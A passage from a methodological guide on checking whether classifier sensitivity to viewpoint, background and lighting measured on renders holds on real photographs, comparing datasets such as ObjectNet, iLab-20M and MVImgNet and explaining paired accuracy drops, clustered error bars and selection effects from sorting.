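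It can also be hard to know which way the object faces. Software can work out how the camera moved during a video, but two videos of chairs may start from different sides, so "90 degrees from the first frame" could mean the side of one chair and the front of another. *Objectron* (2020) provides a hand-drawn 3D box for each object, which gives its orientation relative to the camera, along with the camera's position in every frame. The paper reports that the estimated camera path drifted by less than 2% of its length, and most clips are under ten seconds to keep the drift small. For a claim about azimuth in natural surroundings, *Objectron* is the more convenient choice if it covers the right categories.

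### Staged photographs at home

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues drew the factors at random for each photograph instead of changing one factor and holding everything else fixed. Photographs taken in kitchens and in bedrooms, for example, should on average contain a similar mix of objects and poses. Differences between two groups of pictures then come from the factor used to group them, apart from chance and any failure to follow the instructions.

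Each worker was asked to place an object in one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), in one of 50 rotations, and to photograph it from one of three viewpoints (the top, 45 degrees or the side). The workers saw no example picture, because it might have steered them towards a certain kind of object. Instead, they saw an animated block with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from an ordinary position into the requested one. The block in its final position then appeared over the picture on their phone, and they lined up the object with it.

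These poses can be off by up to about 20 degrees, which is accurate enough to distinguish an upright chair from one on its side, but not to test the 8-degree tilts that Alcorn and colleagues reported. The records also give the requested rotations, and Barbu and colleagues, who requested them, warn that the actual rotations are less evenly spread.

The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 after checking each one by hand. About 23% were photographs of screens, from people who didn't have the object. 20% came from centres where many workers would have shared the same backgrounds, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or something private. Some images had several of these problems. Removing them was clearly right, but it made the draw less random, because awkward requests probably failed more often than easy ones.

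Some confounds remain in the images that passed. For example, an upright chair stands by itself, but an upside-down lamp needs a hand or a prop. Barbu and colleagues gave no instructions on how to support the objects, and they acknowledge that workers held some kinds of object more than others and that the poses still depend partly on the kind of object. Workers also chose the lighting, the spot within the room and the amount of clutter. ObjectNet therefore can't be used to check findings on lighting, and its "kitchen" label covers whatever part of a kitchen the worker chose.

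Barbu and colleagues and Borji (2021) disagree about how cluttered the pictures are. Barbu and colleagues say that the objects are mostly central and unobstructed and that many backgrounds are not very cluttered. Borji's *Contemplating real-world object classification* argues that many pictures contain several objects, whereas ImageNet's usually contain one, so a classifier may correctly name an object other than the labelled one. He drew boxes around the labelled object in 18,574 images, and the models he tested did markedly better on the boxes than on the whole pictures. Some of the loss on whole pictures therefore seems to come from the other objects and the surroundings rather than the pose. He also found wrong labels, light too dim to see by, and objects hidden by the hand holding them. Using his boxes would reduce the effect of other objects and surroundings but would not fix these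 other problems.

ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 match an ImageNet category. Those 113 classes contain the 18,574 images, or about 164 per class. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, so most combinations have no picture for a given class. The design also doesn't show the same chair in all the settings. Researchers can use ObjectNet to compare the average result for pictures taken in kitchens with the average for those taken in bedrooms, but not to see how the result for a particular chair changes as it is rotated.

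The two angles also overlap, because a photograph of an upright chair from above can show the same face as a photograph from the side of a chair tipped towards the camera. The two photographs differ in the floor, the shadows and what holds the chair up. None of the three viewpoints is below the object, so ObjectNet shows the underside only when the worker has turned the object over. ObjectNet is therefore a fair match for renders in which the object rotates, but a poor one for renders in which the camera moves underneath.

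All of these comparisons require the room, viewpoint and rotation labels for each image. Barbu and colleagues write that every image has these labels, and that their website offers "additional per-image annotations", without specifying which. The description of a public copy of the images on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists the matching ImageNet labels but doesn't mention rooms, viewpoints or rotations. Public release of the factor labels is therefore unconfirmed. Anyone planning to use ObjectNet to test one factor needs these labels first, because without them it yields only a single score that mixes all three factors, unless someone labels the pictures again by eye.

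ObjectNet's licence bans training but otherwise allows research and commercial use. Anyone who posts an image online has to keep its red border, so that people can recognize test images and leave them out of training sets. Testers have to remove the border before the test. According to the description on Hugging Face, it is two pixels wide in the original files, not one as stated in the documentation.

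### The collections compared

The table shows which factors each collection can vary and how cleanly. A dash means the tester has to check the terms of use with the distributor.

| Collection | Objects | What varies | Can the factors be separated? | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-20M | About 700 toy vehicles, 15 categories | 8 turntable angles, 11 camera positions, 5 lights, 3 focus settings, about 23 backgrounds per toy | Yes, but backgrounds match the category | Free; distributed on hard drives |
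| NORB | 50 painted toys, 5 categories | 648 views, 6 lights | Yes | – |
| COIL-100 | 100 objects, about one per category | 72 angles | Only the angle varies | – |
| ALOI | 1,000 objects, about one per category | 72 angles; direction and colour of light | One factor at a time | – |
| RGB-D Object | 300 household objects, 51 categories | Full turn, 3 camera heights | Yes | – |
| CURE-OR | 100 objects | 5 orientations, 5 backgrounds | Yes | – |
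| DAISO-10 | A few everyday objects | Orientation, light | Yes | – |
| CUTE | Two objects per category | Rotation, light | Yes, in the controlled part | CC-BY-4.0, which requires credit |
| Toybox | 360 household objects and toys, 12 categories | Full turns about each axis, position, distance | Mostly, but the hand moves with the object | Download from Zenodo, 110 GB |
| iCubWorld Transformations | 200 household objects, 20 categories | Rotation, distance, background | Roughly; angles not recorded | Available online |
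| CO3D | About 19,000 real objects, 50 categories | Camera path around the object | No; background and light change with the view | – |
| MVImgNet | Real objects, 238 categories | Camera path around the object | No, as for CO3D | – |
| *Objectron* | Real objects in everyday settings | Camera path, with the object's orientation recorded | No, as for CO3D | – |
| ObjectNet | Household objects, 313 classes (113 in ImageNet) | 4 rooms, 3 viewpoints, 50 rotations | On average, through random assignment | Testing only; factor labels unconfirmed |

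File size is a practical limit for iLab-20M. Borji and colleagues put the full collection at 17.65 terabytes and a version cropped to 256 by 256 pixels at 2.2 terabytes. The cropped version should be enough for most tests, since many classifiers shrink their input to about that size. Toybox is far easier to obtain. The AIVAS Lab at Vanderbilt University made it and offers it in three parts (animals, household objects and vehicles), with a separate folder for each object.

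### Matching a claim to a collection

A suitable collection shows objects that the classifier can name and covers the claimed range of the factor being tested. It keeps the object and the other factors the same while that factor changes, records the factor's value for each picture, and has a licence that allows the planned use.

The tester has to check the viewpoint claim separately for each axis. Yaw is the easiest, since RGB-D Object covers it with real household objects and iLab-20M with vehicles. The tester can then use Objectron to check whether the result holds in ordinary rooms. Pitch and roll require photographs in which the object leaves its base, so the tester should use Toybox for results at each angle. All of Toybox's 12 categories except helicopter, giraffe, horse and duck are among ImageNet's 1,000. ObjectNet adds real furniture and many more classes if the tester has the rotation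 labels.

The iCubWorld recordings in which only the background changes are the best choice for checking the background claim. Pasquale and colleagues found counterparts among ImageNet's 1,000 categories for 11 of their 20 categories. iLab-20M keeps the viewpoint steadier, but its backgrounds are printed scenery. CO3D and MVImgNet are unsuitable because their backgrounds change only when the viewpoint does.

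To test the lighting claim, the tester should use ALOI if the question is about lamp colour, as it was in the renders by Ibrahim and colleagues. iLab-20M and CUTE vary the lighting in other ways. In iLab-20M, switching from one lamp to another mainly changes the direction of the light, while switching on all four also makes the scene brighter, so the tester should keep the four-lamp condition separate from the others.

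Testing the claim about varied training requires a collection with many objects per category, since the tester has to train on some objects and test on others. This rules out COIL-100 and ALOI, and ObjectNet's licence rules it out too. iLab-20M is the obvious choice, with at least 25 toys in each of its 15 categories and a known angle for every picture. Toybox is a smaller alternative that includes views of the objects' undersides.

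Often no collection meets every condition, and the tester has to decide which to give up. Accepting toys is usually better than accepting a missing range of angles. If a classifier has trouble with toys, at least part of that trouble will show up as low accuracy on the upright pictures, but photographs that stop at 30 degrees can't be used to measure accuracy at 90. A confound between view and background is also hard to repair afterwards, although a second collection with a different fault can help. Toybox has hands in front of a plain wall, while ObjectNet has cluttered backgrounds and fewer hands. If accuracy falls by a similar amount in both when the object is turned over, neither the hands nor the clutter is a likely explanation.

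No dataset in the table directly tests the claim about chairs seen from 60 degrees below. The rigs have no views from below, and Toybox has no chairs. CO3D has chairs, but people filmed them from above the seat. ObjectNet has chairs that workers turned over, but the camera was never underneath, the angle may be off by 20 degrees, and the labels may not be available. The tester can restate the claim so that the chair tips and the camera stays still, then use ObjectNet for a rough answer. Testing the original claim would require new photographs, for instance of lightweight chairs on a sheet of thick glass with the camera below. A few dozen chairs photographed from both heights against the same plain background would test that claim better than the millions of images in the table.

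## Measuring sensitivity in the same way on both sides

Once the tester has a precise claim, renders and photographs, they calculate sensitivity for each set of images. The two results are comparable only if they use the same formula on similar objects over the same range of the factor. Some published figures can't be used for this comparison because their formulas would produce a large gap even if the factor had no effect.

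### Four measures

The most direct measure is the drop in accuracy for each object. Let $B_o$ be the images of object $o$ at the baseline value of the factor and $V_o$ its images at the other values. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier labels image $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The drop for one object, and the average over $N$ objects, are

$$d_o = \frac{1}{|B_o|}\sum_{i \in B_o} c_i - \frac{1}{|V_o|}\sum_{i \in V_o} c_i, \qquad D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o} d_o$$

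Averaging within each object first gives every object the same weight. If the tester pooled all the images, a chair with 80 images would count ten times as much as one with eight. Each object is also its own baseline, so a collection of unusually hard chairs does not inflate the drop.

The drop can hide a lot of movement, because new errors and new correct answers cancel. Suppose a classifier is right on 60 of 100 upright objects. After a rotation it gets 20 of those wrong, but it gets 15 of the other 40 right. Accuracy has fallen by only 5 points, although at least 35 answers have changed. The share of changed predictions counts all of them:

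$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\frac{1}{|V_o|}\sum_{v \in V_o}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_{o,v}) \neq \hat{y}(x_{o,0})\right]$$

Here $x_{o,0}$ is one baseline image of the object, $x_{o,v}$ is its image at value $v$, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ. The measure also counts changes from one wrong label to another and switches between near-synonyms such as "cup" and "coffee mug", so a long list of similar labels raises the measured sensitivity.

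Some predictions also change when the factor stays the same. Two photographs of a mug from the same angle differ slightly in focus and noise, whereas a render can be repeated exactly. The tester therefore needs repeat photographs to measure how often the label changes when the factor does not. The three focus settings in iLab-20M and the second revolution in Toybox can serve as rough repeats.

Newer models that answer in words may answer differently when shown the same picture twice, which adds another source of change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. He advises against lowering the setting that controls randomness, since that changes the behaviour being tested.

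A third measure uses the classifier's confidence. Most classifiers convert their raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using the softmax function. If $p_{o,v}$ is the probability of the correct label at view $v$, its variance over the $n$ views of one object is

$$s_o^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{v}\left(p_{o,v} - \bar{p}_o\right)^2$$

Confidence can change even when the label doesn't, so it is useful for lighting, where the drops on rendered images are only 2 or 3 points. *MVImgNet* (2023), which introduced the collection of that name, reports the variance of softmax confidence alongside accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet had a variance of 0.207 and an accuracy of 53.09%. One trained on both ImageNet and MVImgNet had a variance of 0.102 and an accuracy of 77.31%.

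A classifier can have low variance and still perform badly. If it gives the correct label a probability of about 2% from every angle, it has almost no variance and is nearly always wrong. With many views, the variance can hardly exceed $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the mean confidence. This ceiling is lower when a model is mostly right or mostly wrong. If accuracy is a fair stand-in for mean confidence, the ceiling was about 0.249 for the first ResNet-50 and 0.175 for the second. If the variance had stayed at the same share of its ceiling, it would have fallen from 0.207 to about 0.146 just because accuracy rose.

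The tester should also compute the variance within each object, as in the formula. A variance pooled over all photographs includes the difference between easy and hard objects, which has nothing to do with the view.

The last measure is the distance between embeddings. If $f(x)$ is the model's embedding of an image, the cosine distance between the baseline image and another view is

$$\delta_{o,v} = 1 - \frac{f(x_{o,0})\cdot f(x_{o,v})}{\|f(x_{o,0})\|\,\|f(x_{o,v})\|}$$

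Measuring sensitivity by how far an embedding moves requires neither labels nor a list of categories. *Not all Views are Created Equal* detects unstable views from embeddings alone, and reports that they are to some degree separable from stable views in every model it studied. But the size of the move doesn't determine whether the predicted label changes, since a small move near the border between two categories can change it and a large one may not.

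Raw distances are also hard to compare between renders and photographs. Distances among renders may all be small because the renders share the same grey background. A reasonable correction is to divide the average distance between views of one object by the average distance between different objects of the same category in the baseline view. A result of 0.5 means that turning a chair moves its embedding half as far, on average, as replacing it with another chair.

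The accuracy drop should determine the test's result, since the claims from rendered images are about accuracy. The other measures are most useful when accuracy is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to change.

### Matching classes, angles and size

Accuracy may drop by different amounts on renders and photographs because the two sets show different objects. Suppose that turning an object lowers a classifier's accuracy by 50 points on chairs and 10 on mugs, whether the images are renders or photographs. If 80% of the renders and 20% of the photographs show chairs, and the rest show mugs, the average drop is 42 points on renders and 18 on photographs. The graphics would appear to cause more than half of the drop on renders, although they cause none of it. The tester can avoid this by using only classes that occur in both sets, averaging within each class, and giving each class the same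 weight in both sets. The classifier also has to choose from the same list of labels for both, because choosing among 12 names is easier than choosing among 1,000.

Angles need the same treatment. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* offers a practical method for walk-around videos. It uses COLMAP, a program that works out camera positions from overlapping photographs, to find the rotation $R$ between each frame and the first frame of the same video. The standard formula for the size of a rotation is

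$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(R) - 1}{2}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of the rotation matrix. The paper sorts the frames into seven bins, 15 degrees apart from 0 to 90, and keeps the frame nearest the centre of each bin. Every object then contributes one image per angle, however slowly someone walked past part of it.

The tester can sort the renders into the same bins and compute a drop $D_b$ for each bin $b$. The overall drop is $\sum_b w_b D_b$, with the same weights $w_b$ for renders and photographs. If a bin contains no photographs, the tester has to leave it out of the rendered average too. Otherwise the rendered drop includes angles that the photographs don't cover, which are often the hardest ones.

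The single angle $\theta$ doesn't distinguish between types of rotation. Moving a camera 30 degrees around a chair and tilting it sideways by 30 degrees produce the same $\theta$, although the first reveals a new side of the chair and the second only rotates the picture. The claims distinguish yaw, pitch and roll, so the bins should too, where the camera data allow it.

Missing angles are common in MVImgNet because the people filming left objects where they stood. The *Supplement for MVImgNet* gives the example of a sofa against a wall, which nobody could film from behind. It also reports that about 219,000 of roughly 260,000 videos remained after those with bad camera estimates were removed. Programs like COLMAP match details between frames and tend to have trouble with shiny or featureless surfaces, so this step may have removed many metal objects. Metal objects are also hard to render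 well, so the remaining photographs may lack some of the objects whose renders differ most from photographs.

Object size matters. Ibrahim and colleagues found that changing only the size lowered models' scores by more than 20 points on average. The tester can measure size as the share of the picture that the object fills. MVImgNet provides a mask of the object for every frame, and a renderer can produce the same mask. It's best to match the size in the baseline view and then keep the camera distance fixed, because a book turned edge-on fills less of the picture, and enlarging it to compensate would remove part of the effect of turning it.

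Cropping also has to follow the same rule for photographs and renders. Many classifiers trim the edges of a picture before processing it, which can cut off part of a large object in a photograph but leave a small, centred object in a render intact.

### Error bars that count objects

Thousands of images can give a false impression of precision when they show only a few objects. If a classifier recognizes a mug at 40 degrees, it will probably recognize the same mug at 45 degrees, so the second image adds little information. The usual standard error for an accuracy $\bar{c}$ over $n$ images,

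$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{c}(1-\bar{c})}{n}}$$

treats every image as independent and comes out too small.

The same problem arises in reading tests for language models, where several questions refer to one passage. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between answers in the same group. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10 times the usual one, so the tester has to calculate the correction for each dataset.

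Videos and turntables can need a much larger correction because they provide many images of each object. With $m$ images per object and a correlation $\rho$ between the scores of two images of the same object, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For a hypothetical set of 50 objects with 72 views each and an accuracy of 70%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the 3,600 images. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the true value is about 4.6 points. Adding 50 more objects would reduce this error, but doubling the views per object would hardly change it.

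For the paired drop there is a simpler route, since each object has already contributed a single number $d_o$. The standard error depends only on how much these numbers vary:

$$\mathrm{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_o (d_o - D)^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

If the drop varied between objects with a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean drop over 17 objects, the number in Abbas and Deny's test, would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, however many times each object was rendered.

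The tester also needs an error bar for the share of the rendered drop that remains in photographs, $R = D_{\text{photo}}/D_{\text{render}}$. Bootstrapping is the easiest way to get one:

1. Draw as many objects as the rendered set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some objects appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the images of each object together.
2. Do the same for the photographed set. If both sets show the same physical objects, use the same draw for both.
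3. Recompute both drops and $R$.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values of $R$.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average but not for complicated estimators, and it is reasonable to use it for a ratio of two drops. If the claim is about categories in general, not just new objects from the same categories, the tester should draw whole categories rather than individual objects.

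The resulting ranges are often wide. Suppose the rendered drop is 35 points and the photographed drop 21, each with a standard error of 4. The share that remains is 0.6, with a 95% range of about 0.34 to 0.86. Such a test can show that the effect exists in photographs, but not whether most of it remains.

### Choosing the scale beforehand

Even with no measurement error, the share of the drop on renders that remains on photographs depends on the scale. In an invented example, a classifier's accuracy falls from 70% to 35% on renders and from 84% to 63% on photographs. The tester could compare the drops in percentage points, as a proportion of the starting accuracy, or in log-odds. The log-odds of an accuracy $a$ are $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

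| | Renders (70% to 35%) | Photographs (84% to 63%) | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 35 | 21 | 0.60 |
| Relative drop | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Log-odds | 1.47 | 1.13 | 0.77 |

A tester could choose a scale to support either view, reporting that 77% of the rendered finding remains or that half of it disappears. If success required at least two thirds of the drop to remain, the finding would pass in log-odds and fail on the other two scales. The tester therefore has to choose the scale, and the share that counts as success, before looking at the photographs.

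In published results, too, which model looks more sensitive depends on the measure. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, under linear evaluation, a change of pose lowered CLIP's accuracy by 42.40 points from 72.22%, and MAE's by 13.77 points from 21.11%. In points, CLIP looks about three times as sensitive. As a share of starting accuracy, MAE looks slightly worse, with a loss of 65% against CLIP's 59%. In log-odds, CLIP is again more sensitive, with a drop of 1.81 against 1.22.

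Percentage points are the natural choice because researchers in this field usually state their claims in them, and they translate directly into extra mistakes. They work well if the starting accuracies are within a few points of each other. If the starting accuracies are far apart, log-odds are a better main scale, because a low starting accuracy leaves few points to lose. But log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, so they would fail for the rendered lemon that Leclerc and colleagues' classifier always recognized. They also exaggerate small differences near those limits. It would be better to avoid the problem by using separate images to select objects that the classifier recognizes about equally well in the baseline view on both sides.

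### Gaps that come from sorting

ObjectNet is the best-known photographic test of viewpoint and background. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks dating from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 ObjectNet classes that also occur in ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs of those classes. Chance can't explain a drop this large over 18,574 images, but it combines the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint with those of clutter, lighting and the objects themselves.

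To separate the factors, Barbu and colleagues broke down the results of one network, ResNet-152, which scored 29%. They report gaps of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. For background, they computed each class's accuracy in each of the four rooms and sorted the four values from best to worst. They averaged the best values over all classes, then the second-best values, and so on. They expected these averages to be fairly uniform if the room didn't matter.

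That expectation is wrong, because sorting creates a gap out of chance differences. Suppose someone deals the photographs of mugs into four piles at random. The classifier's scores will differ slightly between piles, so one pile will be the best and another the worst. Repeating this for every class, then averaging the best scores and the worst scores separately, produces a consistent gap even though the piles are random. This is a selection effect, a gap produced by picking the best or worst groups after seeing their scores.

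The size of the effect depends on how many photographs are in each pile. With about 164 images per class, each class has about 41 per room, although Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, found that the total for a class ranges from 55 to 284. The following estimate of the noise does not come from either paper. At an accuracy of 29%, the standard error for one class in one room is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.071$$

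or 7.1 points. The best and worst of four random draws from a normal distribution lie on average 2.06 standard deviations apart, which gives a gap of 14.6 points from noise alone. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the classes differ a lot. ResNet-152 scored 60 to 80% on plungers and safety pins but less than 5% on plates and pitchers, and scores near zero vary less by chance. If the accuracies of the classes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected gap is about 13 points.

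Noise alone therefore produces a sorted gap of roughly 13 to 15 points for four rooms, and Barbu and colleagues report 15. For three viewpoints, with about 55 images per class and viewpoint, the same calculation gives 9 to 10 points, while the reported gap is 15.

Background may still have an effect. The variances of a real effect and of noise add, so the noise can't simply be subtracted from the reported gap. If the reported gaps are correct to the nearest point, removing the noise by variance leaves 0 to 9 points for background and 10 to 13 for viewpoint. The viewpoint gap is therefore probably real, though smaller than reported, while the background gap could be anywhere from zero to more than half of the published figure.

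The 20-point gap for rotation is harder to assess. With 50 rotations, each class has about three images per rotation, so the classifier would get all of them right in some rotations and all of them wrong in others. Sorting such small groups would produce a gap close to 100 points, so the reported 20 must come from coarser groups or a different summary. Barbu and colleagues warn that some rotations are missing for some classes and that the later bins contain few images.

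They also claim that accuracy is "mostly restored" to the ImageNet level if one keeps only the better-performing conditions. This claim has the same weakness. Four rooms and three viewpoints make 12 combinations with about 14 images each per class, and picking the best of the 12 after seeing the scores would raise accuracy by 17 to 20 points through noise alone. If one also picks the best rotation, most combinations hold one picture or none, so picking the best combination means picking a picture that the classifier got right. Accuracy then reaches 100% for any class with at least one correct answer.

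The restored accuracy also doesn't rule out another variable, such as lighting, as the main cause of the drop, though one of the conference reviewers of the paper by Barbu and colleagues took it as evidence against that. If some of the photographs are badly lit, choosing the conditions with the highest accuracy will tend to select those with fewer badly lit photographs.

### Recomputing the gap

The tester can fix the problem in several ways if the room and viewpoint labels are available. One is to skip the sorting and compare all kitchen photographs with all bedroom photographs, averaged over the 113 classes. Each room has about 4,600 images, so chance differences between two rooms would usually be below 2 points, though they could be somewhat larger because the average worker sent in 16 pictures from the same home. But this comparison can miss real effects that cancel out, such as kettles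 being easier in kitchens and pillows being easier in bedrooms. To avoid this, the tester can write down the typical room for each class before seeing any scores, then compare typical rooms with the others.

The tester can also keep the sorting and measure how much of the gap is noise. To do this, the tester shuffles the room labels among the photographs of each class, sorts again, and repeats this a thousand times. The real gap has to be clearly larger than these shuffled gaps, which sorting produces even when the room can't matter. Alternatively, the tester can use half of the photographs to find the best and worst room for each class and the other half to measure the difference between those rooms. If the room has no real effect, that difference is zero on average.

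This problem also affects measures of how much a model's accuracy varies between groups of people. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures they tested, including the gap between the best and worst group, were too high on average. The error was larger with more groups, because each group was smaller. By the same logic, a factor with 50 values will seem to matter more than one with four, even if neither matters.

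Their correction applies to the variance between groups. If $Y_k$ is the measured accuracy in group $k$ and $\hat{\sigma}_k$ its standard error, the corrected variance for $K$ groups is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}\left(Y_k - \bar{Y}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

The first term is the observed variance, and the second is the part expected from noise. The correction can change the conclusion. On a dataset of incomes, one measure of accuracy seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups, but after a version of this correction the data were compatible with no difference.

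Bootstrapping works for an average drop, but it doesn't solve the problem for measures of spread, because each resample adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical accuracy, the ordinary 95% bootstrap range never included the true variance of zero in 1,000 runs. Applying the formula above to each resample didn't help. Only a second correction, for the noise from resampling, brought the ranges' coverage close to or above the intended 95%.

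### Best of several and worst of several

Sorting also affects scores that use only the best view of each object, such as the best-of-12 score in *Objaverse*. If a classifier is right on each view 30% of the time, and the views are independent, the chance that it is right on at least one of 12 is

$$1 - 0.7^{12} \approx 0.986$$

A score of 98.6% would then seem to be 69 points above the average, although no view is easier than any other.

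The actual gap in *Objaverse* was much smaller because views of one object are far from independent. The model with the best average was right on 32.9% of the renders and on at least one render for 52.1% of the objects. The objects it never recognized add nothing to the average, so it must have been right on about 63% of the views of the others (32.9 divided by 52.1). Orientation may explain the errors on the other 37% of those views, but so may ordinary uncertainty about objects the model barely recognizes. To separate the two, the tester has to choose the ordinary view in advance.

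Scores that use the worst view have the opposite fault. A classifier with a 90% chance of being right on each of 12 independent views gets all 12 right for only 28% of objects. The smallest rotation that causes an error, such as Alcorn and colleagues' 8-degree figure for pitch, has the same fault because it falls as the researcher tries more rotations.

These scores all change with the number of views, which usually differs between renders and photographs. A renderer can produce 180 views of an object, while iLab-20M's turntable provides only eight. The lowest score among 180 views will almost always be lower than the lowest among eight, so the renders would look more damaging even if they were perfect copies of the photographs. If a published claim uses a best or worst view, the tester should draw equal numbers of views at matching angles from both sets, or compute the average drop from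 the raw results.

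## Viewpoint in pretrained models

Tests on photographs confirm that pretrained models do worse when the view changes, though the losses are mostly smaller than on renders. Nearly all of these photographs were taken from different positions around an upright object, whereas the 29.5-point loss that Abbas and Deny measured on renders also covers objects lying on their sides or hanging upside down. The photographs are therefore fairly good evidence about the effect of moving the camera around an object, but poor evidence about the effect of tipping the object over.

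Few of the photographic studies report the accuracy drop defined above. Some measure how steady a model's confidence is, how well it outlines an object, or whether it can match two views of the same object. These results are only indirect evidence of how often a classifier would give the wrong label.

### Adding walk-around videos to the training data

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone reached 53.09% accuracy on MVImgNet frames, with a confidence variance of 0.207. One trained on a mixture of ImageNet and MVImgNet reached 77.31%, with a variance of 0.102. The mixture included 100,000 videos.

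The 24-point gain may have causes other than seeing objects from more sides. The test frames come from the same collection as the added training frames, MVImgNet, and have similar phone video, motion blur and rooms. A model could improve on them by getting used to phone video, even if every training frame showed the object from the front. It could also learn which categories are common in MVImgNet, which supplied about 500,000 of the 700,000 training pictures.

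The list of labels may also have contributed. According to the *Supplement for MVImgNet*, the mixture has 1,100 categories, about 100 more than ImageNet. If the test set included any of the extra categories, the ImageNet-only model would have got those images wrong because it had no labels for them.

Most of the gain came from the first 20,000 videos, which brought accuracy to 75.03%. The next 80,000 added 2.28 points. This would fit a model that was mainly adapting to the look of the videos, which is much the same for every object. But 20,000 objects may also be enough to learn most of what there is to learn about views, so the pattern isn't proof.

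The variance is a little more encouraging. As a share of the maximum possible at each model's accuracy, it was 83% for the ImageNet-only model, 64% with 20,000 videos and 58% with 100,000, so predictions became steadier than the higher accuracy alone would explain. But the ImageNet-only model's variance of 0.207 is suspiciously high for a variance within objects. The maximum is 0.249, which would leave at most 0.042 for differences between objects, although some objects are surely hard to recognize from every side. The published figure may therefore be pooled over all frames.

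A better control would train two models on the same 100,000 videos. The first would train on five frames per video spread over the camera's whole path, and the second on five frames close to the starting view. The objects, rooms and phones would be the same for both, so any advantage of the first model at 60 to 90 degrees from the starting view would be due to viewpoint.

### Views at which the embedding changes suddenly

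*Not all Views are Created Equal* comes closest to running one test on both kinds of picture. Its renders come from Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO), a set of 3D product models, and show 8,200 household objects in 103 categories. Its photographs are frames from CO3D. For nine pretrained models, the researchers looked for views at which a small movement of the camera changes the embedding a lot. They defined the instability of a view $v$ as its average cosine distance from the neighbouring views $N(v)$:

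$$\text{ins}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} d\big(f(v), f(u)\big)$$

The researchers counted the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable and used a clustering method to split them into two groups. They called the tighter group accidental because most of its renders showed an object from an angle that hides its shape, such as a painting seen edge-on. They called the other group out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training pictures, although the clustering does not measure how rare these views were in training.

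The table shows the accuracy on each group. The last two columns are averages over the nine models, each with a final layer trained on other objects from the same collection. For CLIP on renders, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the top five. The researchers recommend this because many ABO categories overlap.

| Views | CLIP, renders (top 5) | CLIP, photographs (top 1) | Trained final layer, renders | Trained final layer, photographs |
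|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.74% | 78.58% | 94.2% | 97.4% |
| Out-of-distribution | 42.56% | 68.45% | 80.5% | 87.8% |
| Accidental | 3.00% | 48.36% | 70.7% | 75.0% |

All nine models did best on stable views and worst on accidental ones, on both renders and photographs. The sizes of the losses matched less closely. Without extra training, CLIP lost 26 points on out-of-distribution renders and 10 on out-of-distribution photographs. On accidental views, it lost 66 points on renders and 30 on photographs. With a trained final layer, the average loss on accidental views was almost the same for both, at 23.5 points on renders and 22.5 on photographs.

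That last match may be a coincidence rather than strong support for the renders. In CO3D, the accidental group includes frames in which something temporarily hides the object, and other unstable frames are blurred or appear upside down. A model can therefore fail because of the blur or the obstruction rather than the angle. The two collections also differ in their categories and label lists, so they do not meet the matching conditions set out earlier. The table of results may contain an error, since MAE scores exactly 93.97% on stable views in both collections.

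How the researchers chose views adds to the problem. They selected frames where the model's own embedding had moved a lot, and a model is likely to do worse on such frames whatever made the embedding move. For the renders, one person judged 1,000 accidental and 1,000 ordinary views, and the models' groupings agreed with that person's judgments 78.3% of the time on average. The researchers report no such check for the photographs. Repeating the comparison after removing blurred and obstructed CO3D frames by hand would be more useful than adding more models.

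The models also disagreed about which views were out-of-distribution. The researchers measured agreement by intersection over union, the number of views that both models put in a group divided by the number that either did. It averaged 0.52 for accidental views and only 0.12 for out-of-distribution ones. (The 0.99 for stable views means little, because two models that each marked a random 3% as unstable would still reach about 0.94.) Edge-on views are hard for nearly every model, presumably because the picture contains so little. The other difficult angles around an upright object seem to differ between models, so a tester can't assume that angles that are hard for one model will be hard for another.

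### How the loss grows with the angle

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (December 2025) measures how well models mark out an object at known angles, whereas none of the results so far measure performance at known angles. The researchers stored patches of MVImgNet reference frames with their correct labels. The program then predicted the label of each patch in a new frame by combining the labels of the 30 most similar stored patches. The score is again intersection over union, this time the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the area covered by either, averaged over 15 object classes and the background.

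In the hardest version, all reference frames came from the start of the videos, and the test frames were 15 to 90 degrees away. The easiest version had reference frames every 30 degrees. The third column of numbers gives the largest drop in score between neighbouring angles in the hardest version, as a share of the model's score at 0 degrees.

| Model | References every 30° | References at 0° only | Largest fall over one 15° step |
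|---|---|---|---|
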